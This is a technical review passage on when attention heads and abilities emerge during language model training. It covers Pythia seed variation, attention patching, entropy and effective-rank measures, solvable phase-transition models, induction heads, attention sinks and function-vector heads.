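Before turning to artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds of each size. They tested each ability with a single prompt. The copying prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. The other prompts tested whether a model could repeat a word it had seen earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify an indirect object. In the indirect object task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and the model must work out that John gave something to Mary.

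They counted an ability as present if the correct token was the model's most likely next token at the final checkpoint. For a prompt $x$ with the correct answer $y^*$, the point of emergence is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \arg\max_y p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\}$$

where $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at checkpoint $t$. If a model first succeeded at step 41,000 after failing at step 40,000, they recorded 40,500. They found this point by binary search, which needs about eight evaluations instead of 154 but assumes that a model never loses the ability again. They report that they checked this assumption.

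All ten seeds learned the copying prompt at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size. Even small models learned to repeat a word fairly early. Identifying the indirect object was harder, and at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), most seeds often still couldn't do it.

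The probability of the correct token also jumped, which matters because scoring only whether that token ranks first can make gradual progress look sudden. In one 410-million-parameter run, this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a related split between finished networks. They trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed, and the clusters remained when the researchers measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy.

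The cause of the variation between Pythia seeds is less clear. Baherwani and colleagues attribute it to the initial weights. But van der Wal and colleagues, who trained nine of the ten seeds at each size, also changed how the training text was shuffled and packed, so each run saw different sequences. Either difference could have affected the timing.

Van der Wal and colleagues also suggest that core functions such as induction heads emerge at a consistent stage of training, regardless of model size or random seed. This may be compatible with the variable timing of copying, because a model can have induction heads and still prefer a wrong token on a particular prompt.

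Using one prompt gives a precise date for when an ability emerges, but that date is specific to the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to solve different examples of the same task emerged at different times. They also compared copying prompts in 410-million-parameter models trained from ten different seeds, and only seven of the models succeeded on every prompt.

### Patching later attention maps into an earlier checkpoint

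To test whether the new attention patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded a head's attention map. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier model, replacing that head's map with the later one but keeping the earlier model's value vectors and all its other weights. The head's output is then $S'V$, where $S'$ is the later map and $V$ contains the earlier value vectors.

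They did this for each head separately, ranked the heads by how much the correct token's probability rose, and then patched up to 16 of the highest-ranked heads together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Patching more heads generally had a larger effect, but for copying, the two most influential heads alone recovered most of the difference. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy.

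The experiment shows that the earlier model could already use the right attention patterns when given them. This is stronger evidence than a drop in entropy at the same checkpoint, because the experiment changes the attention and measures the effect on the answer. However, the researchers chose the heads on the same prompt they used to show the effect, so its size may be partly specific to that prompt. Choosing the heads on one prompt and patching them on another would be a stricter test.

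The heads overlap only partly between prompts. For two copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the two sets of 16 heads had an average of six in common. This is well above chance, but the overlap ranged from ten heads in one seed to two in another.

Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they don't show how abruptly the probability rose or whether the two copying heads formed at the same time. They also don't show whether the attention patterns began to form well before the probability rose, as they did in the window-sum networks. Patching shows that the patterns were enough to produce most of the improvement, but it doesn't show when each one formed.

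New training runs can be monitored more closely. Baherwani and colleagues trained their own 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps to see whether training on artificial data first would make abilities appear sooner. Recording attention maps that often would help establish the order of events. Copying did not appear in any of these runs, so such a test would need longer training or a different ability.

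### What an average over all heads would have shown

The drop in the linear map task would have been easy to miss in a network-wide average. Suppose that two heads attend evenly to the 16 inputs at every output position, and that each then narrows its attention to three inputs at one of those positions. The entropy of each of these two heads, summed over the 16 output positions, falls by about 4%, but the average over all eight heads falls by less than 1%. The average would keep falling as the network learned more rows, but a researcher could easily mistake these small steps for a slow drift.

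The problem is worse in a language model such as Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads. Many of them change during the same interval, often for reasons unrelated to the task.

Averaging the attention maps of different heads before computing the entropy can hide even large changes. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, added two loss functions that encouraged individual heads to focus on different regions of an image. They compared the resulting model with one trained without these losses, on a scale where even attention scores 1:

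| | Ordinary training | With the focusing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each head's entropy | 0.884 | 0.749 |
| Entropy of the attention averaged over heads | 0.927 | 0.917 |

Each head had become much more selective, but together the heads still covered most of the image. The difference in the second row is about 14 times smaller than in the first.

### Drops in entropy without a known pattern

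Even the entropies of individual heads don't directly show how many parts of a task a network has learned. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to predict a token from three groups of four earlier positions. The groups differed in how strongly they affected the answer. All three heads first focused on the most important group. One later moved to the second group, and another eventually moved to the third.

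In the first stage, three heads sharpened but the network learned only one part of the task. In the later stages, the network could learn something new without a drop in entropy. For example, a head that moves from attending evenly to four tokens to attending evenly to four others has an entropy of 1.39 before and after. One of the Pythia heads for indirect objects changed in a similar way, moving most of its attention from "John" to "Mary". Entropy doesn't depend on which token receives the attention, so it can easily miss such a correction.

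Entropy can also fall when a network reorganizes an ability it already has. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models learn to write "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is". All ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter model had learned this by about step 2,000, with a median accuracy of 96.9%. The heads that carried information about the subject often changed later, while the behavior stayed broadly stable. In Pythia 1B, two heads carried this information early in training and a different head carried it later. If the new head's attention sharpened as it took over, its entropy would fall without the model gaining a new ability.

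The heads that matter when an ability first appears may therefore differ from those that matter in the finished model. Patching attention maps only at the point of emergence would identify the two early heads in Pythia 1B but miss the later one. Repeating the test at later checkpoints would reveal the change.

When the correct attention pattern isn't known, a drop in one head's entropy is best treated as a reason to examine that head. The drop could come from a newly learned pattern, unstable training or an attention sink. Patching the sharper attention map into the preceding checkpoint can help distinguish these causes. This doesn't require knowing the correct pattern, but it does need a prompt with a known correct answer, so it can't identify an ability that nobody has thought to test.

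## Solvable models of attention: transitions derived from theory

In every case so far, researchers computed a measure on checkpoints and looked for a jump in the curve. For a few very simple models of attention, they can instead calculate where a phase transition occurs, in the strict sense used in physics. These calculations vary the amount of training data, not the training step.

### First-order and second-order transitions

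Suppose that a single number $m$, the order parameter, describes the structure a network's attention has learned, with $m = 0$ for none. The Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over networks given the data, often has the form

$$p(m) \propto e^{-\Lambda s(m)}$$

Here $s(m)$ acts as a free energy, which is low if attention with that value of $m$ fits the data well and needs only small weights. $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the system. If two values of $m$ differ by 0.01 in $s$, the one with lower $s$ is 1.1 times as probable when $\Lambda = 10$, but 22,000 times as probable when $\Lambda = 1{,}000$. In the limit of infinite $\Lambda$, only the lowest point of $s$ matters. A phase transition is a break in how that point depends on the amount of data.

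In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero beyond a critical point. A simple example is

$$s(m) = \tfrac{r}{2} m^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} m^4$$

where $r$ falls as the data grow. As long as $r$ is positive, the lowest point is $m = 0$. Once $r$ is negative, there are two equally low points at $m = \pm\sqrt{-r}$, so $r = -0.01$ gives 0.1 and $r = -0.04$ gives 0.2. Near $r = 0$ the valley around zero becomes very flat and $m$ fluctuates more, which can give advance warning.

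In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. This happens, for example, with

$$s(m) = \tfrac{r}{2} m^2 - m^4 + \tfrac{1}{2} m^6$$

At $r = 1$, this equals $\tfrac{1}{2} m^2 (1 - m^2)^2$, which has equally deep valleys at $m = 0$ and $m = \pm 1$. The valley at zero is the deepest when $r$ is slightly above 1, and the valleys near $\pm 1$ are the deepest when $r$ is slightly below 1. The valley at zero doesn't disappear until $r = 0$, so a network can remain there long after a better solution exists.

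A crossover is a fast change without any such break, even in an infinitely large system.

### A head that copies the previous token

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of theory to the first of the two heads in an induction circuit. A single attention head reads 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five. At each position it must return the previous token, except at the first position, where it must return the last token in the sequence.

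The attention map has 625 entries, but the symmetry of the task suggests that two patterns are enough to describe it:

$$G = c_1 \frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G \frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}$$

$L$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones, and $G^*$ has a 1 wherever a position attends to its predecessor and 0 elsewhere. The order parameter $c_1$ measures pooling (even attention to all tokens), and $c_G$ measures copying. Both patterns require larger weights but improve the fit, and the improvement matters more as the number of training sequences grows.

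The result depends on the type of attention. Linear attention uses the raw scores divided by $L$, so a head's attention weights can all be zero, in which case the head contributes nothing. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a softmax head with no learned structure already pools information across tokens.

| Training sequences | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No contribution | Pooling |
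| 100 | Pooling | Pooling |
| About 300 | Copying begins to appear | Jump to copying |
| 800 | Clear copying | Clear copying |

For linear attention, pooling begins with a second-order transition. Lavie and colleagues place this transition near 100 sequences in their experiments, but their formula gives about 23, which fits better with their report that attention departs from zero at around 20.

Copying then replaces pooling in a crossover, centered at about 320 sequences according to the theory. The model is symmetric in that reversing the signs of both the attention weights and the output weights leaves its answers unchanged, so each solution has an equally good mirror image. The network settles on one of the two when pooling begins. From then on, pooling also pushes $c_G$ slightly away from zero, so copying doesn't start from exactly zero and there is no second transition.

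In softmax attention, the weights sum to one, so the amount of copying determines the amount of pooling. This leaves one order parameter and two valleys, one near even attention and one at copying. The copying valley becomes the deeper one at about 300 sequences, so the transition is first-order.

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory by training ten networks at each of 14 data sizes. They used Adam, followed by a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the posterior. With softmax, the measured order parameter and loss agreed closely with the theory, and the two patterns accounted for almost the whole attention map. With linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck in worse solutions, and the researchers excluded these based on their loss, without looking at their attention. Excluding them is reasonable for testing a theory of the best solution, but the full set of networks would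 match the theory less well. In the noisy runs, attention deviated from the two patterns during the crossover, although the patterns still captured over 80% of it.

The experiments can't distinguish a jump at the softmax transition from a very steep rise, because the data sizes around it were 275, 300 and 400 sequences. The evidence for a jump comes from the theory, which assumes a very wide network and strong regularization (pressure toward small weights).

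### From positional to semantic attention

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) studied an attention head that can solve its task in two ways. Each input is two tokens, represented by random vectors of length $d$. The correct output mixes the tokens according to two attention matrices. One matrix depends on the tokens' content. The other is fixed, and in it each position gives 60% of its attention to itself and 40% to the other position. In the main example, the fixed matrix has a weight of 30%.

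The model learns a single vector $Q$, which serves for both queries and keys. In the positional solution, $Q$ aligns with the vectors that encode position, so attention depends partly on where a token is. In the semantic solution, $Q$ aligns with the hidden direction that determines the content-based part of the target. The two order parameters are the overlaps of $Q$ with the positional vectors and with the hidden direction, and only one of them is nonzero in each solution.

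Both solutions are local minima of the training loss. The positional solution has the lower loss when there are few training examples relative to $d$, and the semantic solution does above a critical ratio of examples to $d$. The lowest-loss solution therefore switches abruptly from one overlap to the other, as in a first-order transition. The critical ratio generally rises with the weight of the fixed matrix, because the effect of content is then harder to detect.

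In the positional regime, the head made larger errors than a linear layer that can use only position. It outperformed that layer only after the switch to semantic attention, in some cases with considerably more data.

Simulations with $d = 1{,}000$ agreed well with the calculated losses and overlaps, but Cui and colleagues started gradient descent close to the solution they wanted to reach. For the semantic solution, this required knowing the hidden direction in advance. From random starting weights, training could end in either solution or get stuck in a different one. A network therefore may not learn the semantic solution even when there is enough data for that solution to be best.

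The same paper shows that two such solutions can also exist in a more ordinary transformer. In the histogram task, the network must replace each token with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so A, D, D, C becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. Cui and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on this task, with some weights frozen at zero so that attention could use only position in one and only content in the other. Both exceeded 99.8% test accuracy.

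In the positional version, each token gave about 42% of its attention to itself and 6% or 7% to each of the others, whatever the tokens were. The network's later layers did the counting. In the semantic version, identical tokens attended more strongly to one another. When the researchers unfroze the weights, added a little noise and trained for another 100 epochs, both solutions persisted, and the weights moved less than 1% as far as in the original training.

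The histogram experiment shows that one network can solve a task in two stable ways. It doesn't show a transition between them, because the researchers didn't vary the amount of data.

### Amount of data and training step

All these transitions appear when comparing separately trained networks. A softmax network trained on 200 sequences learns to pool, and a separate one trained on 400 learns to copy. Neither has to switch from one solution to the other at any particular training step.

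In a single run on a fixed data set, the amount of data stays constant, so the best solution doesn't change. When a network groks modular addition, the training loss and weight decay favor the same solutions throughout training. The network's algorithm changes because the optimizer takes time to find one of these solutions.

The weights also move only slightly at each step, so attention passes through intermediate patterns even when theory predicts a first-order jump between finished networks. Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying under softmax attention emerges without a precursor and is intrinsically unpredictable. Their theory supports this for a series of networks trained on more and more data, but it doesn't show that frequent checkpoints of one run would give no warning.

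When every batch is new, the number of examples seen grows with each training step, so the amount of data and the number of steps are more closely related. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, derived an exact link between them for one such case. In their model, one token in each sequence carries a signal along a hidden direction, and the attention heads must find that token. The signal's sign and strength vary from sequence to sequence, so different heads need to respond to opposite signs.

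Let $m$ be the heads' overlap with the hidden direction, and let $C$ measure how strongly the loss curves downward as $m$ moves away from zero. If the network trains on new data from very small initial weights, the overlap at first grows exponentially:

$$m(t) = m(0)\,e^{Ct}$$

The time it takes to become noticeable is therefore proportional to $1/C$. For networks trained to convergence on a fixed data set, the training objective near zero is, up to a constant,

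$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by the length of the token vectors, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization. Zero stops being a minimum when $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$. Doubling $C$ thus halves both the data required and the training time. In simulations with vectors of length 5,000, both transitions occurred close to the predicted values.

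The transition in the amount of data is second-order, so the overlap of the finished networks grows continuously as the amount of data increases, but during training the same instability produces a long plateau and then a rapid rise. In those simulations the overlap started at around 0.000014. If it grows exponentially up to 0.1, it spends 74% of the growth time below 0.01. A sudden rise during training is therefore not evidence of a first-order transition.

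The exact link holds only for the first direction learned, and only when regularization is strong and the initial weights are vanishingly small. Catteau and colleagues expect the same mechanism to operate under more realistic conditions, but with different critical values.

They looked for a similar transition in a small BERT model with four layers of eight attention heads each. They trained it on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences and measured how often its best head attended most to a word's grammatical parent, such as the verb for its subject. This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. With larger sets, it also rose abruptly during training, while networks trained on small sets overfitted early.

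This suggests that the sudden appearance of grammatical attention in BERT depends partly on having enough data. The evidence is weaker than the solvable model's, because the researchers evaluated each network at its lowest validation loss instead of training it to convergence. The data size at which the score rose also depended on the learning rate, which shouldn't matter if the transition depended only on which solution is best.

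Chen and colleagues conjecture more generally that transitions in the posterior underlie sudden changes in training. In their toy model, the loss fell and the local learning coefficient rose both with more training steps and with more data. Catteau and colleagues are more cautious and note that some changes may come purely from training dynamics.

Training separate networks to convergence on data sets of different sizes would help distinguish these cases. If the new solution has the lowest regularized loss only above a certain data size, this transition with data size may help explain when the solution appears during training on new examples. If it has the lowest regularized loss at every size tested, the delay during training must have another cause, such as the weak early gradients that slow the learning of attention.

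### Order parameters and general measures

The order parameters in these models identify the solution. Effective rank and attention entropy don't, and some of the transitions leave them almost unchanged.

In the model of Cui and colleagues, the combined query and key matrix is $QQ^\top$, which has only one nonzero singular value. Its effective rank is therefore exactly 1 in both the positional and the semantic solution, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The overlaps do distinguish them, but computing the semantic overlap requires the hidden direction, which researchers know only because they constructed the task.

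Attention entropy does little better on the histogram task. For the example sequence B, B, C, C, D, D, B, B, B, B, the published attention maps give an average entropy of about 1.94 for the positional solution and 2.05 for the semantic one, out of a maximum of 2.30. Comparing attention maps across different sequences separates the two solutions easily, because only the semantic maps change with the tokens.

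The effective rank of the attention map would detect the copying transition under softmax. It is 1 when attention is uniform and 25 when copying is perfect, because the map then has 25 equal singular values. However, a head that attended to the next token instead of the previous one would also have an effective rank of 25.

Effective rank would also be a misleading measure of how much the head copies. If a head spreads 90% of its attention evenly over all tokens and gives the other 10% to the previous one, the map has one singular value of 1 and 24 of 0.1. The effective rank is 17 when computed from these values, but only 3 when computed from their squares. In linear attention, effective rank can't measure how strongly a head pools, because it stays the same when the whole map is multiplied by a constant.

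A general measure can even respond to a change that brings no useful learning. In another version of Catteau and colleagues' model, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips at random. With weak regularization and an intermediate amount of data, the two heads come to differ only because they fit accidental features of the training examples, and neither aligns with the flipping part. The effective rank of the matrix whose rows are the two heads' weight vectors would rise above 1 at this point, before either head had learned to use the flipping part.

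## Induction heads and attention sinks in billion-parameter models

The copying head in the solvable models performs the first of the two steps in an induction circuit. The formation of the whole circuit is the best-known abrupt change in language model training. Olsson and colleagues described it in 2022, but their strongest evidence came from small models, and later work on larger ones has complicated their account.

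### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply the first half of the induction-head circuit, had no bump and gained little in-context learning.

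To test the connection, the researchers let each head mix the key vectors of neighboring tokens:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$, a number between 0 and 1. A single head can then find a token by what came before it, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models with this change learned to use their context, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning.

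Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large models. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they removed no heads from the full-scale ones and had only 15 checkpoints of each, so two separate changes could easily seem simultaneous. Simultaneous changes could also have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn during the phase change to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

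Later experiments strengthened the case in small networks. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained transformers to label an item by finding its match in the context. At first they chose at random between the two labels in the context, and the loss dropped suddenly when induction circuits formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used 19 numbers to describe the training of a minimal transformer. Three of them together make up the induction head, and when only those three could change, the loss dropped in nearly the same way, but slightly earlier.

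### Dating the heads and the sinks

Xu tracked induction heads and attention sinks in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 small MLPs, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu aimed for ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but used only eight for OLMoE.

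On the artificial sequences described earlier, an induction head at the second A should attend to B. Xu counts a head as an induction head if B gets at least 50 times as much attention as an average token. A sink head must give the first token at least 30 times the average, and no other pattern can score higher. In a sequence of 256 tokens, 30 times the average is only about a tenth of the head's attention.

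| Billions of training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| First checkpoint with 10% sink heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| First checkpoint with 50% sink heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |
| Final share of sink heads | 58% | 81% | 76% |

Xu concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE, measured in tokens, and that sinks spread abruptly in OLMo but gradually in the other two models.

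The ratio of 10 to 20 compares when the first three induction heads appear with when half of all heads are sinks. If each kind is counted as starting when a model has three of them, the order is clear only in OLMo, which had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and, according to Xu's tables, no sink heads at 52 billion. OLMoE already had nine sink heads at 20 billion tokens, its earliest available checkpoint. Pythia reached three of each kind between 1 and 6 billion tokens.

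Each date also marks only the end of the interval in which the change happened. OLMoE's induction heads could have formed at any point in the first 20 billion tokens, and its sinks passed 50% somewhere between 104 and 419 billion. The sinks therefore took at least 5 times as many tokens as the induction heads, and the ratio has no upper limit. In OLMo, the ratio could be anything from 5 to 26.

Pythia's induction heads are easier to date. In a separate test at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found a head whose attention to the induction target was 125 times the average. So at least one induction head had formed by then, well before the 6 billion tokens in the table and slightly before the window that Olsson and colleagues reported.

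In OLMo's sudden change, the share of sink heads rose from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training, so the share rose by an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. The supposedly gradual rises averaged 0.48 points per billion in Pythia (from 6 to 80 billion tokens) and 0.46 in OLMoE (from 20 to 104 billion). Sinks therefore spread at about the same average rate in all three models, but OLMo's rise looks steeper on a logarithmic scale because it came later.

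The jump could still have happened over a short stretch of training, and more checkpoints might show whether it did. Xu calls the two OLMo checkpoints adjacent, but AI2, which trained the model, announced the release of one checkpoint every 1,000 steps in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), which would put 69 more between them. For OLMoE, AI2 released one every 5,000 steps, so there are 14 unused checkpoints between 104 and 419 billion tokens, but none before 20 billion.

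The threshold could also create a jump in the number of sink heads. If many heads slowly raised their attention to the first token from 8% to 12%, they would all become sink heads at about the same time. Plotting the average attention to the first token would show whether this happened. The change in OLMo was large, however fast it happened. At 117 billion tokens, OLMo had 19 sink heads, all in three neighboring layers. At 264 billion, it had 180, spread across 14 of its 16 layers. None of the three models had sink heads in its first two layers at any checkpoint.

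Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, saying both were trained on the same data set, DCLM. But AI2 lists OLMo's training data as Dolma 1.7 in its model card and as Dolma in its *OLMo Release notes* (2024). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the data. It also uses only one training run of each model.

### Why sinks confound attention entropy

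Suppose a head can attend to 256 tokens, puts 90% of its attention on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Its entropy is 0.88, compared with 5.55 for even attention. The entropy is the same whether the favored token is the one an induction head should copy or the first token of the text.

Sinks are also far more numerous than induction heads. OLMo gained 161 sink heads between 117 and 264 billion tokens, while its final induction circuit has three heads. If all of these heads went from spreading attention evenly to putting 90% on one token, the sinks would lower the average entropy over the model's 256 heads by 2.9 and the induction heads by 0.05. A researcher looking for induction heads in the average would instead find the spread of sinks, which happened long after the induction heads had formed.

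Measuring entropy on random tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found sinks there too. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that in Pythia 410M, the very large first-token activation that accompanies sinks appears at layer 5 regardless of the input.

One remedy is to leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. In the example above, the sink head's entropy becomes 5.54, while the induction head's stays at about 0.88. This works poorly for a head that puts almost all its attention on the first token, because the small remainder may hardly affect its output. A head may also attend mostly to the first token on ordinary text and still copy when a phrase is repeated, so it's safer to measure heads on text that contains the relevant pattern.

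Sinks distort effective rank too. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied a gate that multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, chosen according to the current token. The gate lets a head shrink its output without a sink. In two models they trained with Pythia 410M's architecture, average attention to the first token at the end of training was 8.4% without the gate and 1.3% with it. Linear probes on the two models' layers predicted the next token about equally well.

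In a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, the attention output had a higher effective rank across the positions of a text after the gate than before it. If every position attends mainly to the first token, all the outputs share a large component, which concentrates the spectrum in one direction. The gate weakened this component most at the positions and in the directions where sinks were strongest.

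Xu reports nearly the opposite, that sink heads keep a high effective rank through much of training. The results may differ because Xu compares outputs across 2,000 sequences instead of across positions in one text. If every sequence starts with a different random token, a head fixed on the first position receives a different value vector each time, and its output varies in many directions. The same sink could therefore raise effective rank when measured across sequences and lower it when measured across positions.

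### A rise in rank before induction

In Pythia 1B, the effective rank of the strongest final induction head rose well before the head attended to the right token:

| Billions of tokens | Effective rank of the head's output | Attention to B, relative to an average token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu found that effective rank was elevated at or before the formation of all ten final induction heads examined across the three models. Other heads showed the same rise, which limits its use as an early warning for induction heads. It appeared in heads that formed early and later lost the induction pattern. In the examples Xu plots, it also appeared in sink heads, two to four checkpoints before they formed, compared with one or two for induction heads. Sink heads and general-purpose heads from the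 first two layers ranked above the induction circuit in accumulated effective rank.

The table also suggests that the early rise had little to do with induction. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head's output already varied in many directions, but the head gave B only a fifth as much attention as an average token. Its effective rank then halved before rising again. To find out how much warning the measure gives, a researcher would need to count the heads that show an early rise but never become induction heads.

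### The circuit keeps changing

The heads that first perform induction are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. Xu measured the overlap between the first and final circuits as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, and found 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

Despite these similar numbers, the circuits changed in different ways. OLMo's circuit only gained heads. In Pythia, three early heads lost the pattern and another head acquired it. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from about 160 times the average attention to 3 times or less. Because the circuits have only a few heads, adding or removing one changes the overlap considerably, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold for an induction head from 30 to 100.

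To see whether the former induction heads still mattered, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured how often the model predicted B:

| Heads removed | Change at formation | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early heads that became sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Pythia: final induction circuit | | −3.8 points |
| OLMoE: early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
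| OLMoE: one of these, now a duplicate-token head | | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE: another, now a sink | | −0.3 points |

A duplicate-token head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token, here the first A, instead of the token after it. Heads that turned into sinks stopped contributing to induction, while those that became duplicate-token heads still helped. When Xu removed another OLMoE head, which attended to duplicates throughout training and never passed the induction screen, accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by about 0.5 points.

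The final models predicted B only 4–5% of the time on these random sequences, so a loss of 3 or 4 percentage points removes most of their accuracy. But at such low accuracy the random controls also vary a lot, and Xu used only four to eight of them per comparison. It is also unclear how duplicate-token heads help, since the standard induction circuit doesn't need them. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a variant that does, in which one head finds the earlier occurrence and another moves one position forward. But that variant relies on position information that GPT-2 adds to its representations, and Llama-style models such as OLMoE don't add it there.

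One attention head can take over from another, as in the subject–verb circuit that Yao and colleagues studied. This changes the entropy and rank of both heads, even though the model still uses the same algorithm.

### Function-vector heads

Some induction heads later take on the more abstract role of function-vector heads, which supply a vector representing the task in a prompt. In "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for example, the model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified function-vector heads by averaging a head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserting the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

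In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. These steps are approximate because the study used eight checkpoints per model. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to function vectors, though they consider that the same heads may do several jobs. One could test the first idea by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

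The later heads, called function-vector heads, matter more for learning a task from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them greatly reduced accuracy, even with the strongest induction heads left in place. Removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did no more harm than removing random heads. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which compared losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, a different measure from accuracy on a task learned from examples. On that loss measure, induction heads mattered more in models with at least 345 million parameters.

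The function-vector scores rose gradually from step 16,000 to the end of training. A search for sudden jumps would therefore find the induction heads but probably miss the heads that the larger models depend on most for such tasks. Xu's screen also has no category for function-vector heads, so some heads that seemed to become idle attention sinks on random sequences may carry function vectors on other prompts.

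### Steady influence from the training data

The abrupt formation of induction heads might suggest that a model has just seen some especially useful text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such text by estimating how much each training example $z$ promotes a particular head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $f$ measures how well the head performs induction, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ approximates the curvature of the loss. The gradients cover only that head's weights. A positive value means that giving the example slightly more weight in training should make the head better at induction.

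The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters. In retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, delayed the formation of induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect.

The influential examples were spread evenly over training, even though the induction score jumped. When the researchers replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from earlier or later in training, the replacements worked better than random ones. The score continued to rise when they ignored a random 95% of the examples. They conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation and appear once the model has processed enough tokens.

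This is good evidence that the jump in the score isn't triggered by a special batch of text. It is weaker evidence that the trigger is a critical number of tokens, because shuffled training text should supply useful examples at an even rate whatever causes the jump. In the solvable model of Catteau and colleagues, for instance, a steady supply of new data is enough to produce a long plateau and then a rapid rise.

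## Effective rank across the pretraining of language models

Induction heads are a small part of a language model. Li and colleagues looked for changes in the model as a whole by tracking the effective rank of its representations during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The rank fell, rose and fell again, while the loss went down almost steadily.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

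They used checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and of Pythia models with up to 12 billion. From the covariance of the last-token representations of 15,000 web passages, they computed the effective rank and a second number, the exponent $\alpha$ in

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest eigenvalue. A larger exponent means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, an exponent of 0.5 gives an effective rank of about 1,590 and an exponent of 1 gives about 280. Because both numbers summarize the same spectrum, their agreement adds little evidence.

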